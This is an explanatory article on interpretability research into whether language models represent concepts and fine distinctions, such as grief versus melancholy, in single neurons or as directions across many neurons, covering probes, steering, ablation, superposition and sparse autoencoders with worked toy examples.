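# Whether neural networks store concepts and fine distinctions, such as grief versus melancholy, as identifiable internal representations

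## The question, and the parts of a network it concerns

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Such models can write about grief and melancholy as different things. A paragraph on grief will usually mention a death, while one on melancholy may describe only a grey afternoon and give no particular cause. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out what in the network produces this difference and whether they can locate, name and test it.

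The same network turned two requests into two kinds of paragraph, so something inside it must have differed between them. The paragraphs alone don't show what that difference was, because networks that work in different ways could produce the same ones. The network might have one internal state that recurs whenever grief is the subject, in an elegy as much as in a message about a dead dog. Or it might have thousands of separate associations, one linking "funeral" to certain words and another linking "autumn" to others, with nothing in common that could be called grief.

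It also matters whether the network is supposed to have stored a concept, a distinction or a fact. A concept, such as grief, is something the network computes in much the same way across many texts that share few words. A distinction is a difference the network keeps between two concepts. A network might represent sadness well but treat "grief" and "melancholy" as synonyms for it. A fact, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, ties one thing to another. Researchers can show more easily that a fact is stored, because when a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the answer was not in the input, so the network must have stored it during training.

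### Weights and activations

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. A claim that a network has stored something is therefore a claim about its weights. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) say that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, but that the network can re-create it because learning has changed the strengths of the connections between its units.

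Most of the evidence comes from activations because they change with the text, so a researcher can compare those produced by passages about grief with those produced by passages about something else. Weights are the same for every passage, so they don't allow this comparison, and they carry no labels. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also describes how a large weight can join two components that never act together on real text, which can lead a researcher to infer a function that does not exist.

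Activations depend only on the weights and the input. If the same pattern appears across a hundred passages about grief that share no telling vocabulary, the input alone cannot explain it, and the weights must contain whatever produces it. This inference fails when the passages do share vocabulary. A text containing the word "grief" and a text containing "melancholy" produce different activations even in a network with random weights, because the two words enter the network as different numbers. For this reason, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested their measures of emotion on messages that evoke a feeling without naming it, such as a user's report that a dog died that morning.

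Even when an inference of this kind is sound, finding a feature in the activations does not reveal which weights create, use or transform it (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*). A few groups now analyze the weights directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. They then rewrote by hand the part involved in predicting emotions. Cao and colleagues tried a related method on single weight matrices from larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

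### One token's path through the network

The language models in question are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. The example used here is the last token, "with", in the text "After the burial she was overcome with".

The network first looks up a vector for "with", a list of numbers called its embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At this stage the stream holds little more than the word's identity and position in the sentence, with no information about a burial.

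Each layer then makes two additions. Attention reads the streams at earlier positions as well as the current one, so it can bring information about "burial" forward to "with". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) reads only the stream at its own position and computes something new from what attention has gathered there. The stream after any layer is thus a plain sum:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

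After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here "grief" should score high. A researcher can also apply the unembedding after an earlier layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents a tool for exploring where models hold knowledge, and it uses this method to list the tokens that score highest at that point.

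The MLP's output is itself a sum, taken over its hidden units, the neurons. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

MLP(h) = a₁(h)·v₁ + a₂(h)·v₂ + … + aₙ(h)·vₙ

Here h is the stream as the MLP receives it, aᵢ(h) is the activation of neuron i, a single number, and vᵢ is that neuron's output vector. The activation changes with every token, but vᵢ consists of fixed weights. Another set of weights, the neuron's key vector, determines when the neuron fires. The better the stream matches the key, the higher the activation. In models with gated MLPs, the activation can also be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the stream.

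Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (1, 3), and the MLP has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 1 and output vectors (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, −1). The MLP adds 2·(1, 0) + 0·(5, 5) + 1·(0, −1) = (2, −1), so the stream becomes (3, 2). The middle neuron has the largest output vector but adds nothing for this token because its activation is 0. Real models have many more neurons, such as the 442,368 in Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 12,288 each), according to *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of the effects of pushing each neuron alone.

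### Localised, distributed and identifiable

A representation is localised if one or a few components carry it, and distributed if many components carry it jointly. Hinton and colleagues describe a local scheme as one that gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. One of these last two conditions can hold without the other. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses "distributed representation" only for one concept spread over several neurons, and "superposition" for one neuron that encodes several concepts.

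The idea of distributed representation is forty years old. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit Smolensky (1986) with the point that concepts need not line up with individual neurons. Also in 1986, Hinton and colleagues described how a distributed network could store a fine distinction. The patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla would share a part that represents being an ape and differ in the rest. Grief and melancholy would likewise share a pattern for sadness and differ in the rest. But that difference would be hard to locate, because each connection helps store many patterns and it is therefore "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds any one of them, as Hinton and colleagues put it.

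A representation can be identifiable even if it is spread across many neurons. It is identifiable if a procedure picks it out, others can repeat the procedure, and the result predicts what happens on new inputs. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have" and not "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences per task to rank neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, then tested the result on 40 pairs they had held back. When they left about 200 neurons running and held all the others at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. When they held only those 200 at their averages, the preference almost vanished. No single neuron carries agreement, but the procedure finds a set of neurons whose effect on new sentences is predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning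 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

A reading can also be localised without being identifiable. A single neuron may seem to represent a concept on one collection of texts but fit a different description on another. Shone and Dunlap list this old complaint among the reasons researchers abandoned neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that readings of neurons can meet the stricter standard of identifiability if researchers declare in advance the population of texts, the unit of measurement and the resolution, so that others can repeat the reading on new texts or at another stage of training and compare results.

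### Four basic tests

A toy example shows how the standard tools work. Suppose again that the stream has two numbers, and that a researcher records them as the model reads two passages about grief and two about melancholy, none of which names its emotion. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for "mourning" and the second as the score for "wistful", and the model writes the word with the higher score.

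| Passage | Activation | Projection on (1, 0) | First number minus second | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief A | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 | mourning |
| Grief B | (5, 4) | 5 | 1 | mourning |
| Melancholy A | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | wistful |
| Melancholy B | (3, 4) | 3 | −1 | wistful |

The **difference of means** method subtracts one average activation from another. The average activation is (4, 3) on the grief passages and (2, 3) on the melancholy passages, so the difference is (2, 0), a direction that points from melancholy towards grief. Scaling this direction to length one and projecting an activation onto it measures how far the activation lies along it. Sofroniew and colleagues used a variant to obtain what they call emotion vectors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions.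 In the toy case the overall average is (3, 3), so the vector for grief is (1, 0) and the vector for melancholy is (−1, 0). The method finds an average difference between the network's activations on two sets of texts, but not the reason for it. If the grief passages also happen to be longer or more formal, the vector will partly reflect length or formality. A vector can also reflect more than the word that produced it. The tokens that the real "sad" vector promotes most include "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

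A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. On the four passages, it could learn to subtract the second number from the first, which separates the two emotions perfectly. The difference of means does worse here because it gives the value 3 to one grief passage and one melancholy passage. Perhaps the second number tracks formality, which also raises the first number, and the probe has learned to subtract that effect. If the probe also works on passages outside its training set, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use it. A probe can also find only distinctions that someone has labeled.

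In **steering**, the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Adding (2, 0) to the passage Melancholy A turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), and the next word changes from "wistful" to "mourning". This shows that the direction can alter what the model writes, which neither of the previous tests could establish. The size of the change matters a good deal. *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with each neuron's output vector in turn, first adding it and then subtracting it, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies the speaker was not an AI, and in one it was a smallpox virus. The study started with changes 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector. The smallpox reply is therefore poor evidence of what that neuron does in ordinary text without steering.

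**Ablation** means removing a component to see what the network loses. Setting a neuron's activation to zero deletes its term from the MLP's sum. In the toy example, setting the first number to zero makes the model write "wistful" on all four passages. That may exaggerate the damage, since the network never produces a zero there on its own. A gentler version, mean ablation, replaces the number with its average, 3. The model then gets Grief A and Melancholy B right and the other two wrong, no better than guessing, so the first number mattered to the choice. A drop in performance is evidence that the network was relying on the component, though ablating a neuron that serves several purposes affects all of them. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job. On any given pass, most neurons in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have little effect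 on the model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those layers, choosing them afresh on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

### Four views of what the tests find

Researchers who use the same tools disagree about what they have found. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks, so researchers can study most concepts neuron by neuron. A more common view since the early 2020s has been that a concept is a direction across many neurons, which can't be identified from any single neuron. Others think of concepts as lying in a continuous space, where position along a curve or surface determines the meaning. For example, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025)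 describes a model that represents numbers on a helix. Sceptics suspect that probes, vectors and learned dictionaries create much of the order that researchers report finding in the network.

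## The view that single neurons carry the concepts

On this view, researchers should test whether a network distinguishes grief from melancholy by checking its neurons one at a time for those that fire on each. An advantage of this approach is that neurons are already part of the network, whereas a researcher has to choose a direction or train a dictionary to find one. Few defenders of the view now expect exactly one neuron per concept. They claim that a person can describe what nearly every neuron does in a sentence or two, so even if a concept involved thirty neurons, a person could still describe what each one contributes.

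### Early successes and early doubts

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training had used no such labels. They could make the network write a positive or negative review by fixing that unit's value. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They found neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, including emotion neurons that responded to both facial expressions and words for the feeling.

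The best-known counterexample is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The paper explained this by superposition, the proposal that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features share the same ones. If the sharing is arbitrary, we learn almost nothing about how the network works from a list of what makes a neuron fire.

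Neurons in language models appeared even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. In the same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Both studies measured how well a rater could explain a neuron with the tools of the time, so the low scores could have come from poor tools as well as from neurons that had no clear meaning.

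### The old cases re-examined

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretations of neurons he had helped make famous. He now blames much of the confusion on feature visualization, a technique that alters an image step by step until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained so many pictures of cats and dogs that the resulting images included fur and whiskers that weren't needed to activate the neuron, according to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay. His group made the process follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation.

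Neuron 4e:55 was then interpreted as a detector of V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, the jets of water from a fireboat and the tapering front of a car all raise its activation, while wheels, balls and round faces lower it. This interpretation deserves some credit because it covers foxes and fireboats, which the label "cats and cars" would not have led anyone to check. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera squarely, whether a dog or a car. Cammarata adds that no later part of the network recovers a car from that combination, although the superposition account required one to do so.

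InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the most disordered, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary architectural problems that made the late layers overflow. When he applied later design improvements and kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Even if superposition was the wrong explanation for these cases, neurons could mix concepts for other reasons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with no more features than neurons could still represent each feature as a direction spanning several neurons. Something like this may happen in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations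 vary most, and found that the components gave more complete and understandable explanations. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so the result does not refute his claim about modern networks, but it does suggest that whether neurons are readable depends on the network's design.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Counting by pole favours the neuron view, because a neuron that activated positively on weddings and negatively on tax law would count as two clean poles, whereas most earlier researchers would have called it polysemantic.

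The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Qwen's "Titanic" neuron fires most strongly on the ship, but its weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things. In smaller samples that he examined closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases had no arbitrary mixtures. Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of errors in the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word will be "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough estimate and thinks the exact number matters little.

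The deeper difficulty is that "one job" has several meanings. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it plays one causal role
- it does not split into smaller components

A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sound. The inputs it responds to are hardly coherent, but a short description of how the neuron developed accounts for them.

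He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. A neuron extends from what it already detects to something adjacent, and from there to something else. But a chain of small steps can join almost any two things. In an example that 高 gives, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to dogs in a rapeseed field and eventually to broccoli. Anyone could invent such a history after the fact, so the evidence has to come from watching the steps happen. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its hardest-to-interpret neurons, which began to detect adjacent things. This evidence would be more convincing if independent raters could tell these real histories from made-up ones that joined random pairs of inputs.

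Other researchers gave the essay a mixed reception. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but no significant change to the overall picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if a high share of neurons are readable, because someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how they work together.

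### Coarse neurons that split

Cammarata's account predicts that larger networks will have neurons for finer distinctions. He trained the improved InceptionV1 in versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many specific cars. In a more extreme test, he cut one early layer, which all the information had to pass through, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable, but each detected a wider range of features. One of them replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

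The theory of superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack together features that rarely occur at the same time, because those seldom interfere. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, which could explain why those ten neurons did not end up with jumbles of unrelated features. A layer that handles rare and unrelated subjects would be a harder test of the single-neuron view.

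The account predicts that a small language model would have one sorrow neuron, which fires on text about a funeral, a divorce or a grey afternoon. A larger model trained on the same texts would have one neuron for grief at losing a person and another for melancholy, or sadness without a cause. Researchers could check this by training a series of models of increasing size. Above some size, separate neurons for grief and melancholy should appear, and together they should respond to roughly the same texts as the sorrow neuron did in the smaller models. On the superposition account, even the small model could distinguish the two emotions by representing each with a different combination of neurons, though the combinations would overlap and cause some interference.

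A model could distinguish grief from melancholy even if its sorrow neuron fired equally on both. That neuron might fire together with a neuron for death in a passage about grief and with a neuron for autumn in a passage about melancholy, and later layers could use the combination. The model would then represent the distinction in several readable neurons together, not in any single one. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

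### How many neurons a prediction needs

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each token they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of activations and raised loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

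This addresses the worry about weak activations better than choosing a threshold does, because if the weak activations had many unrelated effects, deleting them should have hurt performance more. But the 2.9% is an average over all tokens. Few words in ordinary text depend on whether a sadness is grief or melancholy, so the model could lose that distinction entirely and the average would barely change.

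inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The replication fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, those without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed rose all the same.

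| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same study found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better selection method needs only 12%.

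These results weaken the neuron view less than the title suggests. If larger models split coarse neurons into specific ones, more neurons should contribute to each token. Part of the rise may also come from the way it was measured, since larger models have a lower loss and 2.9% of a smaller number is a stricter limit. The replication does show that a person could not read through all the neurons behind one predicted word, which number 286,000 in the largest Gemma model.

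A narrower question needs far fewer. Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and Stanford, needed only about 200 neurons for the choice between "have" and "has". They measured the model's preference as the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and judged a set of neurons by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with only the set running − preference with no neurons running) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons running)

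Here "not running" means held at an average value. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with no neurons running and 4.8 with only the set running, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95.

Earlier comparisons had found that neurons needed much larger sets than the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary of directions. Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two choices of method. Previous researchers had taken the coordinates of the MLP's output as their neurons, but by that stage the MLP has already added all the output vectors together, so each coordinate blends many neurons. Using the activations before this sum made the sets about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap closed when they ranked neurons by a more accurate estimate of importance:

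importance = (activation on this sentence − activation on its counterpart) × (change in preference per unit of activation)

The counterpart of a sentence about "the secretaries" is the same sentence about "the secretary". To get the last term, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, but ran the final tests on the original model. With both changes, the sets of neurons were as small and as faithful as the sets of SAE features. They also studied a task in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, with the state itself as a hidden intermediate step. Small sets of neurons encoded the state, and steering them changed the answer.

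The agreement result establishes that a few neurons control the choice of verb, but those neurons could all be polysemantic.

### Whether descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour

To test meaning more directly, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. They then gave each description to a second model, the judge, and tested what the judge could predict from it.

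In the detection test, the judge had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts, but those are easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires only on grief and is described as "sad text". Random passages will mostly be recipes, code and sports reports, so the judge will score close to 100% even though the description is too broad. If the alternatives were passages about melancholy, the judge would do no better than chance with the same description. Detection rates against random text are therefore very weak evidence about whether a neuron distinguishes neighbouring concepts.

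Simulation is a harder test of a description. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the test measures how much of that damage is repaired when researchers put back activations that the judge has guessed, token by token, from the description alone. For strong activations, the only ones this result covers, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at most. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions capture at least part of what drives the neurons.

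Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the other components that helped produce or use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one with much larger effects than the rest. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for "tornado", and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

All of these results depend on the texts used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters asks what Goodfire's collection contained and proposes harder material, including gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests that, at minimum, an explanation of a neuron should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Similarly, descriptions of emotion neurons drawn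 from novels and obituaries, where people name their feelings, might fail on a terse message that only implies a feeling.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of this work starts from the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what the neuron contributes when it fires. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is plainly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the same push towards the token "John" to the residual stream. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

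In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports the neuron view on the criterion of causal role, and it comes from a different group and a different model than Goodfire's results. However, the "John" neuron shows why this support may not extend to fine distinctions. Its contribution has a single meaning only at the level of the word and doesn't distinguish the evangelist from the software. Similarly, a neuron that made the word "tears" more likely in passages about both grief and melancholy would pass the same test without distinguishing the two.

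Shone and Dunlap also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. They were responding to the objection that representations change from layer to layer, which would make a reading in one layer worthless in the next. Given their result, a researcher could collect neurons from the whole network that make words of mourning more likely, and compare them in the same terms.

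In a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected single neurons to steer a model and to detect harmful text. The neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Labels alone may explain the classifiers' advantage, but it could also arise if some of the information lay in combinations of neurons.

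Single neurons can be readable even if the residual stream has extra features packed into it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to pack extra features into the stream but not into the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more and that packing features everywhere would cause too much interference. It is plausible that the stream needs compression more, since the hundreds of thousands of neurons in Qwen3-8B all add to a stream that holds only 4,096 numbers at each position.

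## The view that concepts are directions shared by many neurons

Researchers who think of concepts as directions look for a combination of many neurons that represents grief, since there might be no single neuron for it. Most of the evidence for this view comes from sparse autoencoders, which search for directions without using labels. Critics doubt that these directions are features of the network itself rather than products of the autoencoder.

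### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of features, each of which contributes a fixed direction multiplied by its current strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it like this:

activation = x₁·W₁ + x₂·W₂ + x₃·W₃ + …

W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is its strength in the current text. Suppose the first two features are mourning and formality. If a text becomes twice as mournful, the mourning term doubles. If it also becomes formal, a formality term is added to the sum and the mourning term stays the same. The network may compute the strengths in complicated ways, since only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

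This definition gives each feature a single direction. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflated this claim with the essential one, that features add and that a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. A feature could meet both of these conditions and still need several dimensions, so an emotion that varied in two independent ways would not refute the hypothesis.

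Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent concepts as directions because layers consist mostly of multiplications and additions. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a direction in one step, but not a feature with a more complicated form. Another reason to prefer directions to single coordinates applies to the residual stream. If someone rotated everything the layers write to the stream, and reversed the rotation whenever a layer read from it, the model would behave much as before, even though every coordinate would mean something different. This argument does not apply to MLP neurons, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so single neurons could still represent concepts there.

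### More directions than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that an active feature slightly changes the readings of the others.

In a space with many dimensions, the interference can be small. The cosine of two directions measures their overlap, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. For random directions in n dimensions, it averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when n = 4,096. If a text activates the feature of interest and 50 others, all at strength 1, the reading of that feature is 1 plus 50 small errors. Because some errors are positive and others negative, they partly cancel.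 Their total is typically about √50/64, or 0.11, so a reading near 1 is easy to tell from a reading near 0.

The error grows with the number of features active at once, so superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most texts. If 4,096 features were active together, the typical error would be √4,096/64 = 1, as large as the signal. The total number of features matters less, because with 50 active and a threshold of 0.5, interference would make only about three in every million absent features look present.

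Related concepts would probably not have random directions. If the directions for grief and melancholy had a cosine of 0.6 because both involve sadness, a passage purely about grief would give a reading of 1 for grief and 0.6 for melancholy. The gap of 0.4 is about four times its typical error. For two unrelated concepts, the gap would be 1, or about six times its typical error. A network in superposition could therefore keep a fine distinction, but with less margin for error.

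Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them:

stored = W·x

recovered = ReLU(Wᵀ·stored + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it also stored extra features in directions that were no longer perpendicular. In a version with five numbers to represent 20 features, the extra features first appeared in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

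Two concepts can share one number more reliably when each is rare. Suppose positive values represent grief and negative values represent football. A text with grief at 0.8 and no football is stored as 0.8. The readout for grief is then 0.8, and the readout for football is −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0, so both are correct. If a text contains both at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. If the topics appeared independently, they would occur together in a quarter of texts if each appeared in half of them, but in only one text in 10,000 if each appeared in 1%.

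The experiment proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that language models contain it, because the researchers chose features that were rare and outnumbered the dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence that they do. Cammarata disputes the classic cases, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, still found polysemantic neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition.

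They explained this with an example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and guesses among the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that mixes two contexts, even when there is no shortage of directions.

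Interference affects weights as well as activations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference in the weights a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining a network's circuits in general.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If activations are sums of a few directions, it might be possible to recover the directions from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed searching for a set of directions such that adding up a few of them can rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called its dictionary, from activations recorded at one place in a model.

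The encoder first decides how strongly each dictionary entry is present in an activation x. Each entry i has its own weights eᵢ and an offset bᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU sets most of these values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, with length one, and b is a fixed offset:

x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

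loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes using many entries or large values, and λ sets its weight. After training, researchers name an entry by reading the texts on which it fires.

In a toy example of the penalty's effect, the first number in an activation measures how sad a passage is, and the second measures how much it concerns a death. A passage about a bereavement has the activation (3, 4), and the dictionary contains directions for sadness (1, 0), death (0, 1) and grief (0.6, 0.8).

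| Entries used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness at 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 3 | 16.3 |
| Sadness at 3, death at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Grief at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Leaving out the death makes the error large. The other two solutions are exact, but the one with a dedicated grief entry has lower loss, so training favours it.

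### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, the same neurons whose median interpretability score was 0. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One entry fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The entry's direction had a coefficient of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the entry's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody inspecting neurons one at a time would have found the direction for Arabic script.

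The direction view predicts this kind of result, but the researchers chose the example partly because a computer can check for Arabic letters, and no such check exists for melancholy. For a broader comparison, they had a language model read a description of each feature or neuron and predict which words that feature or neuron would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

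They also replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The 4,096-entry dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Next they trained a second model from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that the features were not specific to one model, although both models had learned from the same text.

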